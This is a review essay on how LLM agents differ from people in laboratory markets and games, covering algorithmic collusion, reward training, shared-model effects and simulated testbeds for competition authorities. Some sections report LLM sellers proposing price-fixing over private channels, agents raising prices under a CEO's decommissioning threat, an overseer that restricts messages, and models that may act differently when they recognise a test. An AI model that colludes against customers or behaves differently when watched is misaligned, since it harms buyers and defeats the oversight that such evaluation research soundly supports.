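Suppose a laboratory market needs three people, one fails to arrive, and the researcher uses an LLM agent instead. Even if the agent set the same prices as the missing person would have, its presence could change the result if the other two knew about it. Hiding the agent would avoid that problem but would deceive the participants. Normann and Sternberg told everyone that an agent might be present. This avoids deception but may affect behaviour, so participants in the all-human markets need the same instructions.

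If the agent plays differently from the missing person, the other players may change their own strategies in response, as Anwar and Georgalos's results illustrate. If participants had cooperated with GPT-5.2 only 76% of the time, as they did with one another, joint cooperation could not have reached 83%, because two players can't both cooperate more often than either one does. The people must therefore have behaved differently with GPT-5.2, whether in response to its identity, its conduct or the other differences between the groups.

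Averaging results from all-human and all-machine markets does not reliably predict prices in mixed markets. In Werner's three-firm markets, the average price was 1.86 with three people and 2.26 with three programs. A weighted average would predict 1.99 with one program and 2.13 with two, but the actual prices were 1.32 and 2.48. The programs in the all-machine markets also used a variety of strategies, whereas those in the mixed markets all used the same one. Three copies of that program would settle at a price of 4, and using this figure would make the predictions even less accurate. Mixing different kinds of program can also produce unexpected prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient LLM agent with a Q-learning program that had stopped learning, prices rose only 2% above the Nash level.

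A competition authority that wants to know what happens when one of three sellers adopts an LLM therefore needs data from markets with two people and one LLM agent. It should test both people who know about the agent and people who don't, because a firm's competitors may not disclose how they set prices.

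## Why LLM agents and people behave differently

When LLM agents charge more or less than people in a similar market, the cause could be the text they receive, what they learned in training, or the fact that competing agents are often copies of one model. These explanations lead to different expectations about newer models and different ways to make simulated subjects behave like real ones.

### What the agent sees

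The deployment interface determines what an agent sees, what form its answer takes and how often it decides. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested several interfaces with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the same interface for both firms in each market. In the main market, two firms sold an identical good that cost 0.10 to make. Buyers wanted 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36 and bought them all from the cheaper firm. The monopoly price is therefore 0.36, and the Nash price is at or just above cost.

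| Interface | What the agent sees | What it returns | Instructions | Sellers' share of the gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | Both firms' prices and its own results in each of the last 100 rounds | One price every round | Profit prompt | 85% |
| Distribution, 25 rounds | A summary of its own results at each price | Probabilities for 21 prices, every 25 rounds | Neutral | 5% |
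| Distribution, 50 rounds | A summary of its own results at each price | Probabilities for 21 prices, every 50 rounds | Profit prompt | 5% |

In this market, the sellers' share measures how far the price has risen from cost towards the monopoly price. The single-price agents sold at about 0.32 on average and the other two kinds at about 0.11. In a similar market, Fonseca and Normann's silent human pairs set prices about halfway between cost and the monopoly price. The same model can therefore collude much more or much less than people, depending on its interface.

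Fish and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions can also change prices. But wording can't explain this contrast, because the 50-round agents had the same profit prompt as the single-price agents and still priced near cost.

To find out which part of the interface mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the differentiated market that most LLM pricing studies use, running each version five times. Agents asked for a single price charged roughly the joint monopoly price, and still did when they had to return a distribution or saw a shorter record. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index, and so did replacing the round-by-round record with a summary. Making both changes lowered it further, and the full 50-round interface brought it down to 0.13. Results varied widely between runs, so these effect sizes are rough, but the information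 agents saw clearly mattered more than the form of their answer.

The information agents saw also changed their notes: 96% to 99% discussed the rival when agents saw the full record and the rival's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw only a summary of their own results. A simple search rule that ignores the rival's strategy reproduced the 25-round agents' prices better than any alternative the researchers tried. The rule favours prices that recently earned a profit and tends not to go above its usual range. With that interface, an LLM seems to learn by trial and error, although it could reason about its competitor if it had the data.

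When the two firms used different interfaces, prices did not settle halfway between the two extremes. In one market, a single-price agent faced an agent that returned a price distribution every round, based on a summary. With rival prices visible, both reached the top of the price range after about 45 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, the single-price agent always charged 0.36. Its rival charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less the rest of the time. Undercutting won the rival every buyer in the rounds when it did so, and it ended up with 66% of the total profit.

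When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, the two repeated a cycle that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. The single-price agent charged a high price, and its rival learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The single-price agent then briefly undercut its rival to win back buyers before returning to the high price. The average price was 0.26, well above cost, and the agent with less information earned 71% of the profit. Each of these mixed markets was run only once, for 300 rounds, so we can't tell how often such results would occur.

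The laboratory screen is the interface for human subjects, and what it shows also affects how hard they compete. But nobody has reported giving people these summaries and asking them for a price distribution every 25 rounds. The experiment explains why two groups of LLM agents differ, but it can explain the gap between LLM agents and people only to the extent that people would respond to the same displays in the same way.

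### Recalling the textbook

Teo attributes the difference between LLM agents and people to how models reach their answers. He writes a person's choice as the textbook choice plus a correction, δ, and an LLM's choice as the textbook choice alone. He argues that people deviate from theory because they can't carry out the full calculation and rely on shortcuts, while a model recombines the many worked solutions to famous games in its training data and so skips the step at which people's errors arise. He also argues that telling a model to act human doesn't refute this, because the model then retrieves descriptions of human behaviour.

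The theory makes a different prediction for unfamiliar games. A model must then work out the answer itself, and it should make errors that differ from human ones. The same applies to models that reason at length before answering, since computing budgets and context length limit them, rather than attention and working memory. Teo proposes four tests for telling human deviations from a model's:

- People's deviations should depend on the situation, for example on the stakes or on whether they can identify their opponent.
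- They should lean in the direction that a known bias predicts, such as a dislike of losses.
- In a repeated game, a person's choice should depend on that person's previous choice even after allowing for the state of the game, while a model's should not.
- People's deviations should stay about the same when researchers reword the instructions, while a model's imitation of them should change.

Existing pricing data count against the third prediction. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price depended on its own previous price, even after controlling for the rival's. Rereading their own plans gives agents an obvious reason to be consistent, but the theory doesn't account for this.

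The theory is also hard to apply to oligopoly, because prices well above the one-shot Nash level are wrong for a game played once but can be correct for a repeated one. If pricing at either level counts as retrieving the textbook answer, the theory predicts very little about markets unless it specifies in advance which solution a given prompt will elicit.

Teo's evidence is weaker than his table of fifteen studies suggests. Much of the table rests on abstracts, which he acknowledges rarely give the size of a difference. Some entries also contradict his equation, because GPT-3.5 was further from the textbook choice than people were. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook choice is to defect, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, the textbook choice is to give nothing, but GPT-3.5 gave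 more than people did.

The best support for the theory comes from beauty contests, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five LLMs under the conditions of 16 earlier human experiments, collecting 50 answers per model in each. The table shows average guesses in five of these experiments. The Nash equilibrium is zero.

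| Target and group | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, 18 students | 27.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two thirds, 18 students | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two thirds, 18 game theory conference-goers | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Two thirds, 2 students | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
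| Two thirds, 2 conference-goers | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Every model guessed lower than the students, but against conference-goers the two GPT models guessed about the same as people, or slightly higher in the larger group. The models also adjusted to their opponents, as a good player should. But a low guess can still lose. In the second row, two thirds of the human average is 24.5, so a typical GPT-4o guess of 22 would have done much better among those students than Llama's 2.8.

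The two-player rows are hard to explain with the retrieval theory. If two players guess a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, which is always below the midpoint between them, so the lower number wins and zero can never lose. Economists published this result in 2008, and 37% of conference-goers chose zero, yet Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the models identified the strategy. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that none of the models' written explanations described it correctly. The models may have retrieved the reasoning for the famous many-player game and applied it where a simpler argument was available. That would be a kind of retrieval, but it would produce errors instead of the textbook solution.

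In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) found that LLM agents in a beauty contest reasoned less deeply than people in earlier experiments. Their reasoning fell between level 0, a guess made without considering the other players, and level 1, a best response to such guesses. Differences in models or prompts may explain why this finding conflicts with the results above.

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) studied Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states and wins a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. More than 200 people submitted strategies, and people took all of the top ten places even in a tournament with as many LLM strategies as human ones. Theorists have known equilibria for versions of this game since the mid-twentieth century, but an equilibrium strategy wouldn't necessarily win a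 tournament against people who don't play one. The LLM strategies were also simpler and more stereotyped than the human ones, which is stronger evidence than the rankings that the models neither behaved like people nor reasoned better than them in a game with so many possible moves.

### Training by reward

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used this method to train small LLMs to set prices, then tested whether the models punished a rival that undercut them.

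The test for punishment copies a running market and forces one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single round. Both versions use the same random draws, so later differences come almost entirely from the cut. A response counts as punishment only if rivals lower their prices by more than roughly 30 to 40% of the cut, which is how much they would follow to maximize current profit alone, and the firm that cut its price does not gain from it. Earlier studies of LLM pricing lacked this comparison.

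The table shows Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, before and after training against three different rivals. In each test, the model competed with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Price index | Profit ÷ Nash profit | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.1 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| A program that copies its last price | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
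| A program that often undercuts | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

The model played against a copy of itself and learned to add a fixed markup to its cost, which happened to put its price near the Nash price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, it kept the old markup and charged far too little.

The last two rows show nearly identical prices and profits, but the agents respond differently when one undercuts the other. An agent trained against the price-copying program learned that undercutting was unprofitable because the program always responded. It had no incentive to learn to respond to cuts itself, so two such agents keep prices high only until one of them cuts its price. An agent trained against the undercutting program learned to match its cuts. When two of these agents compete, a 10% cut is unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5% are still profitable. Only four of the nine training runs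 produced pairs that enforced high prices this way.

The agents never learned the most effective response to the undercutting program, a costly price war that would have deterred undercutting for ten rounds. In each training run, they had about 40,000 chances to start a price war and did so between 5 and 23 times. When Tran and Yu forced the agent to start one in a tenth of its responses, it learned the strategy, but in three of four runs it used it mostly in situations like those in training. Older Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience.

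These models are tiny by commercial standards, and they were trained and tested in the same market, so the experiment doesn't establish that reward training caused the high prices of GPT-4 or Gemini. It does show that reward training can produce a cartel's profits with or without a cartel's strategy, depending on which competitors the agent faced in training. People bring expectations about retaliation into the laboratory, while these agents could learn to respond to a behaviour only after encountering it in training.

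Tran and Yu also tested nine kinds of pricing agent that had received only a prompt. Only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It fully matched a visible 10% cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many of the others charged high prices for reasons that had little to do with rivals. Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the prices in its prompt were multiplied by ten, which doesn't change the economics of the market.

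The absence of punishment weakens the idea that models recall repeated-game theory, because a model that applied the theory would punish. It also confirms a doubt about the regression that Fish and colleagues used to look for punishment. An agent told to care only about the current round, which therefore had no reason to punish, produced the same kind of positive coefficient on its rival's previous price.

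### Copies of one model

Two sellers who ask the same LLM for advice may get similar answers, which could keep prices high without any strategy. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models this mathematically with two sellers who each charge a high or a low price. If the profitability of high prices, r, is 1.5, one of the values the model allows, a seller earns the following.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
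|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma, since the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Both sellers follow the advice of one LLM. In each round, the LLM leans towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. Each seller receives advice that matches that leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. A setting that makes the LLM's answers less random raises ρ.

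The developer periodically retrains the LLM on the sellers' results. θ rises if sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than those who charged the low price, and falls otherwise.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. Both sellers charge high in 41% of rounds, both charge low in 41%, and they differ in the other 18%. A seller who charges high then earns on average

(0.41 × 3 + 0.09 × 1.5) / 0.50 = 2.73,

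and one who charges low earns

(0.09 × 3.5 + 0.41 × 2) / 0.50 = 2.27.

Retraining therefore pushes the LLM towards high prices. If ρ is only 0.7, the sellers disagree more often, the averages become 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining pushes the other way. High prices can last only when ρ exceeds

(1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2,

which is about 0.79 here. With ρ at 0.9, an LLM that starts with θ above roughly 0.08 ends up near 0.92, and both sellers charge high about three quarters of the time. An LLM that starts lower ends up recommending low prices. Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes the high-price outcome more certain for an LLM that starts on that side of the line.

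A seller in this market who ignored the advice and charged a low price against a high-price rival would earn 3.5 instead of 3, and nobody would punish it. High prices persist because retraining compares average earnings, and sellers who charge high prices usually face a rival who received the same advice. Retraining therefore attributes to the high price a benefit that comes from both sellers receiving the same advice. Two copies of a model that happen to cut output together in a Cournot market could make the same mistake.

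In a revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that the market moves back towards competition when the link between the model's leaning and sellers' prices weakens, for example if sellers use different AI providers or ignore some of the advice. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect for older pricing software. In its theoretical model, consumers are worse off when firms' algorithms make more closely correlated predictions.

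*The Symmetry Trap*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, studies games in which players do best by choosing different actions. Identical agents get stuck choosing the same action, so they all do worse. Copies of one model might therefore agree on a high price easily but struggle to decide which of them should supply which customers.

Experiments with LLM agents give the shared-origin explanation mixed support, and they show that sharing a model is not enough to keep prices high. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, both firms used Gemini 3 Flash, yet some pairs priced near the monopoly price and others near cost. The small models that Tran and Yu trained against copies of themselves also ended up near the Nash equilibrium.

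Agents may not need to share a model to collude. In the two-good Cournot markets of *Institutional AI*, models from different companies divided the goods at least as often as copies of the same model did, and Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. Cao and Hu's theory can accommodate these results, because developers train on overlapping text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. But if every LLM counts as related to every other, mixing models can't test that explanation. None of these experiments included retraining on sellers' results, which is the most distinctive part of the theory.

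### Persona prompts and training on human choices

A researcher can try to close the gap by describing a person for the model to imitate. Alekseenko and colleagues did this throughout, telling each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. The guesses in the table above therefore come from models imitating students or conference-goers, and most were still too low.

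Personas were better at reproducing differences between groups. When the target was half the average, Claude guessed 5 on average when playing a member of a group with high scores on a test of careful thinking, and 21 when playing a member of a low-scoring group. GPT-4o guessed 9 and 23. People with high scores also guess lower. All five models guessed higher as members of an angry group, as angry people did in the original experiment.

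The models matched people less closely on sadness than on anger. The human experiment found no clear effect of sadness, but four of the five models guessed between 2 and 14 points higher in a sad group than in a neutral one, and the fifth guessed 7 points lower. The models may have learned the common belief that emotions cloud judgement and applied it to every emotion. Researchers who use personas to predict an effect that hasn't been tested on people can't tell whether their result is like the one for anger or the one for sadness.

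Rewording the prompt also changed some results. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, GPT-4o mini's mean guess rose from 22 to 34, close to the human mean of 37, while Claude's barely changed. A researcher could easily find a wording that makes one model look human in one game, but that would be little evidence that the model would look human in another.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a particular kind of data. Kolluri and colleagues (2025), whom Teo cites, fine-tuned LLMs on responses from past social science experiments. Their model's answers were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's, and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. Teo correctly concludes that fine-tuning hasn't closed the gap, but a 36% improvement gives little reason to think it can't.

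That training data came from social science experiments in general, though, and a market participant also has to respond to a rival over many rounds. Matching human answers more closely also doesn't guarantee accurate treatment effects, as Li and Ji found with prompts. The repeated prisoner's dilemma would be a good next test because so much human data exists for it. Researchers could fine-tune a model on 31 of the 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability in Dal Bó and Fréchette's collection, then test whether it predicts behavior in the remaining one. To be worthwhile, it would have to predict better than the simple learning model of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder.

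### Will better models behave more like people?

Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes, measured by number of parameters (the adjustable values set in training). This gives a rough idea of what happens as models improve.

| Target | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 49.3 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 27.1 |
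| Two thirds of the average | 53.0 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 36.7 |

The gap between the models and people narrowed as the models approached human performance, then widened as they passed it. For the first target, the 70-billion-parameter model came within about a point of the human average, and the largest model overshot it. For the second, two models came within three points of the human average, one above and one below, but the largest fell well below it. A researcher who tested only the first four sizes would have expected larger models to behave more like people.

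Results from other games fit this pattern less well. In pricing with the profit prompt, GPT-4 earned almost the full monopoly profit, while GPT-5.2 earned less than half of the possible gain over Nash, closer to what typical human pairs earn. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Zheng and colleagues, the reasoning models almost always defected, so they behaved less like people than GPT-4o did. The explanations also lead to different predictions.

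| Explanation | What should happen as models improve | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Nothing in particular: the gap depends on what designers show the agents | The gap stays the same when people and agents see the same display |
| Textbook recall | The gap widens wherever people depart from theory, once models know the theory well | Models play an unfamiliar game as close to theory as a famous one |
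| Training by reward | It depends on the rivals in training, though wider exploration should make punishment more common | A model responds to a forced price cut in the same way before and after reward training |
| Shared origin | The gap widens if answers become more consistent or sellers rely on fewer models | Unrelated models price as high as copies do |

More than one explanation may be right, so an experiment should vary several causes at once. Fonseca and Normann's two-seller market would be a good place to start because its rules are simple and human data already exist. Researchers should change the cost and the maximum price to avoid familiar or conspicuous numbers. They could give half of the human pairs the full record of both sellers' prices and the other half a summary of their own results. LLM agents would get the same two displays and make decisions as often as the people do.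 Some pairs of agents would be two copies of one model, and others would be models from different developers.

If the summary lowers human prices as much as it lowers the agents' prices, the display affects both groups equally, and any remaining gap between them has another cause. If people keep their prices up without seeing their rival's, the agents must be using the information differently. If mixed pairs of models charge less than pairs of copies, that would suggest shared origin helps keep prices up. This inference depends on testing each model against its own copies, because one developer's model might charge less against any rival.

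Late in each game, the software should replace one seller's price with a lower one for a single round, after warning everyone at the start that this could happen. The sellers' responses would show whether people and agents who set similar prices also use similar strategies. Running the same test on an open model from before and after its reward training would isolate what that training contributed. Researchers could test whether agents are recalling textbook answers by adding a second market with an unfamiliar rule for dividing buyers and an equilibrium they have worked out but not published.

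Reading the agents' reasoning can't replace these comparisons, though it would take less work. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied nine LLMs in markets with two and three sellers and found that the most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intent to cooperate but not about how it arrived at its prices. An agent's notes may therefore show its goal without explaining why it behaves differently from a person.

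## What the comparison means for safety tests built from simulated agents

Competition authorities and AI developers want to know how LLM agents will behave in a market before anyone relies on them there. One way to find out is to use a testbed, a simulated environment where researchers observe AI agents to predict how they would behave in use. Whether the differences between LLM agents and people invalidate a prediction depends on whom the simulated agents represent.

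### Forecasting agents and forecasting people

Suppose two online pharmacies plan to let the same LLM set their prices, and a competition authority simulates the market first. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The agents settle at a collusion index of 0.6, while pairs of people in the same market average 0.3. The authority should forecast 0.6, whether or not the agents behave like people. The human figure is still useful because it suggests that prices will rise when the LLM replaces human managers.

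The simulation does need to match what the pharmacies will use: the model, the instructions, the data the agent sees, how often it decides and who its rivals are. If the simulated agents see each other's prices and the real ones see only their own sales, the forecast could be far too high, since a change of display has moved one model from near-monopoly prices to near cost. Human control matters too. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that algorithms that encourage collusion when every firm uses them can make a market more competitive when only some firms adopt them and people keep control.

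Now suppose the authority wants to know whether the risk of losing customers would keep pharmacies from raising prices, and uses LLMs to simulate the shoppers. One pharmacy has 100 customers who pay 10 for a medicine that costs it 6, so it earns 400. It considers charging 12. If 40 simulated shoppers leave, it would earn 60 × 6 = 360, and the authority concludes that the pharmacy won't raise the price. But if only 15 real shoppers would leave, the pharmacy would earn 85 × 6 = 510, so it raises the price. The simulated shoppers are useful for this test only if they respond to a price increase as people do, so the test requires a treatment-effect match.

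Some simulations need both kinds of resemblance. If only one pharmacy adopts the LLM, the authority needs the real agent to play that pharmacy and preferably a real person to play the other, because mixed markets have produced surprising results.

### A collusion score for each model

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) turns the two-seller pricing market from the earlier GPT-4 experiments into a test. Each model's score is the collusion index of the two agents' average price at the end of a run. The researchers ran 21 markets for each of six models and 12 for GPT-4.1. They also gave each model three runs without a competitor to see whether it could find the most profitable price.

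| Model | Collusion score | Runs that found the best price alone | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 | 0.28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 | 0.18 |

Each developer's newer models scored lower. There are enough runs to be confident that GPT-4o priced higher than GPT-5 in this set-up, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is hard to interpret because the model never found the best price on its own. The three-run check is also lenient, because a model that finds the best price half the time would pass all three runs one time in eight.

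The scoring also hides some behaviour, because it counts any run below the Nash price as 0 and any run above the monopoly price as 1. A model with half its runs at an index of −0.5 and half at 0.5 would therefore score 0.25, even though its average price is exactly the Nash price.

The test doesn't need human subjects because it supports forecasts about AI agents. But it lacks a check that its scores hold when the wording changes or predict anything outside the simulation. The researchers ran such checks on the other tests in *EconEvals*. In a test of patience, for example, they gave the user 36 different names and found little effect. They didn't do the same for pricing, where we know wording can matter a great deal. They call the collusion results preliminary and kept the experiment small because long runs with several agents are expensive.

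### Auctions in which sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each trader could exchange one lot per round. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 sellers, and the messaging test had ten sessions per condition.

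| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | $450 |

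Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. Their clearest evidence comes from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which rated how much each seller's reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. The trade prices are weaker evidence, because the intervals with and without messages overlap. Sellers earned less on average when they could talk. Their profits imply that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without, so they seem to have held out for high prices and lost sales.

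The rating model gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the ratings ten times. This shows that it is consistent, but a model that misclassified ordinary patience as coordination could be just as consistent. Comparing a sample of its ratings with those of competition lawyers would be a better check.

The benchmark is also a problem. The paper treats $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, supply equals demand at every price between $80 and $100. At $96, sellers therefore kept most of the gain from each trade, which they could do without colluding. A sixth seller would fix this, because competition for five buyers should then push the price down to $80.

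Pressure from the CEO has a large effect, but it isn't clearly collusion either. The message told sellers that management scored them on the average price of their completed trades and would decommission any that failed to keep healthy margins. A seller with those instructions has reason to ask for a high price whatever the others do. Agrawal and colleagues also raise this possibility.

The results on oversight are more useful. The overseer read the sellers' messages and, if it found strong evidence of collusion, limited all further messages to five characters. Oversight lowered the average price by about $4, but it made almost no difference when the prompt included the CEO's message. A firm that plans to rely on monitoring should test it on agents given the same sales targets they will have in practice.

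These auctions support forecasts about AI sellers that trade with AI buyers. No people took part, so the auctions can't show what human buyers would pay. LLM buyers may be poor substitutes for people here, because LLM traders in other double auctions have haggled one cent at a time and missed profitable trades.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes auctions with three LLM buyers, three LLM sellers and an optional message channel. The agents had eight rounds to maximise their profit, and the instructions didn't suggest coordinating. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. o3 was also one of the 13 models it judged, and its share was 51%.

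Many of the quoted messages are plain attempts to fix prices, with sellers proposing minimum prices or taking turns to win. These messages matter even if prices didn't rise, because authorities dealing with human cartels have concentrated on explicit communication (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). The post is therefore good evidence for the narrow claim that models from several developers will propose price-fixing when they have a profit goal and a private channel.

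The percentages are less reliable. In one game where sellers couldn't message one another, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed to ask 40 and bid 64 so that they would trade at 52. o3 gave the game a 9, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are bargaining, not fixing prices among competitors, even if the agreement would break the rules of a sealed-bid auction. The prompt also told agents that they were only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have encouraged them to treat legal compliance as someone else's job. The post gives no competitive price for comparison, no number of games per model and no human check of o3's scores.

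### Agents that share a budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies shared resources in workplaces and everyday life instead of markets. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent with jobs to run, and the agents share a computing budget that is too small for all the jobs. The study compares teams in which each user has their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. It covers 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models from 2026.

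On the computing budget, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Some failures came from the way the software delivered messages. In group food orders and bookings, the other agents sent a user's special request to the agent that completed the order 94% to 99% of the time, but the request was in that agent's context before it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and the agent honoured the request in 73% of them. In reruns without the rule, it did so in 46%.

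*Worse Together* supports forecasts about AI agents better than the auctions do, because its agents use realistic tools, and software scores the outcomes from logs. However, Claude models judged whether agents invented claims or interfered with one another's jobs without consent, and nobody compared those judgments with human ones. The main text also has no human teams, so an organisation choosing between AI and human assistants can't learn from it which would cope better. That gap doesn't weaken the finding that separate agents often do worse than one coordinator.

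Coordination counts as success in *Worse Together* but as failure in the auctions. A single agent that served every seller in a market would be a monopolist. Training a model to be better at sharing a budget might also make it better at fixing prices, so developers who do this should also measure price fixing.

### How forecasts go wrong

Small changes in wording can reverse a conclusion. In another part of *Worse Together*, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues added three instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. A testbed with one prompt samples only one of the many prompts that real users will write.

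Using the same model in every role can create problems that a mixed group might avoid. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between an option with room for six jobs and one with room for two. When they all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the same option in all 24 trials, and each group completed only six jobs. The researchers could explain the average loss by assuming the agents chose independently with the same probabilities, so the crowding needn't involve any strategy. Similarly, high prices among copies of one model may disappear when a different model joins the market.

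Sellers in a simulated session react to one another, so each session provides only one independent observation. Ten of Agrawal and colleagues' sessions therefore provide ten, even though they contain up to 1,500 asking prices. The average prices with and without messages differ by $2.81, with a standard error of about $1.50. Halving that error would take about 40 sessions per condition.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that does might compete harder than it would in use, to appear safe, or collude more freely because no real customer will pay. Prompts often contain clues that the market is a test. In *EconEvals*, for example, the pricing agents have a tool that shows which "attempt" they are on, which a shop's pricing software would probably not need. GPT-5 could have scored 0.04 because it competes or because it noticed a collusion test, and researchers can't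 tell which from the prices alone. They could look for remarks about testing in the agents' reasoning. They could also run the same market twice, once with an openly artificial description and once with records that look like a real shop's, and see whether the prices differ.

Results also go out of date, and most of the published evidence predates the models in use in December 2026. Trends across models are a poor substitute for new tests. GPT-5.2 charged well above the Nash price in the separate pricing study by Fish and colleagues, even though OpenAI's scores in *EconEvals* fell from 0.71 to 0.32 to 0.04 over three models, a trend that suggested it would compete hard. The pricing study used a different agent design and a higher reasoning setting, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the model.

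### Evidence from real markets

Testbeds need to be checked against real markets, and the best existing field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In it, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often stations changed prices, how quickly they reacted to rivals, and how they responded to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion.

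Stations might adopt software for reasons that also affect their profits, such as growing local demand. The researchers therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% when estimated this way. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. Stations in those markets also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did.

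This is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory. The pattern in two-station markets also resembles the one in Werner's two-firm markets, where prices rose sharply only when programs ran both firms. But the study didn't test LLM agents, since the software came into use five years before ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't observe how the software worked and didn't know whether competing stations used the same product.

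In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) cover far more of the economy but measure adoption less directly. They count a US firm as an adopter if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. Such jobs rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 1.34% in early 2024. Between 2010 and 2023, a rise of one extra percentage point in a firm's AI share of pricing jobs was associated with about 0.26% more growth in its markup and 1.1% more growth in sales. The association with markups is statistically significant only with controls for other features of the firms.

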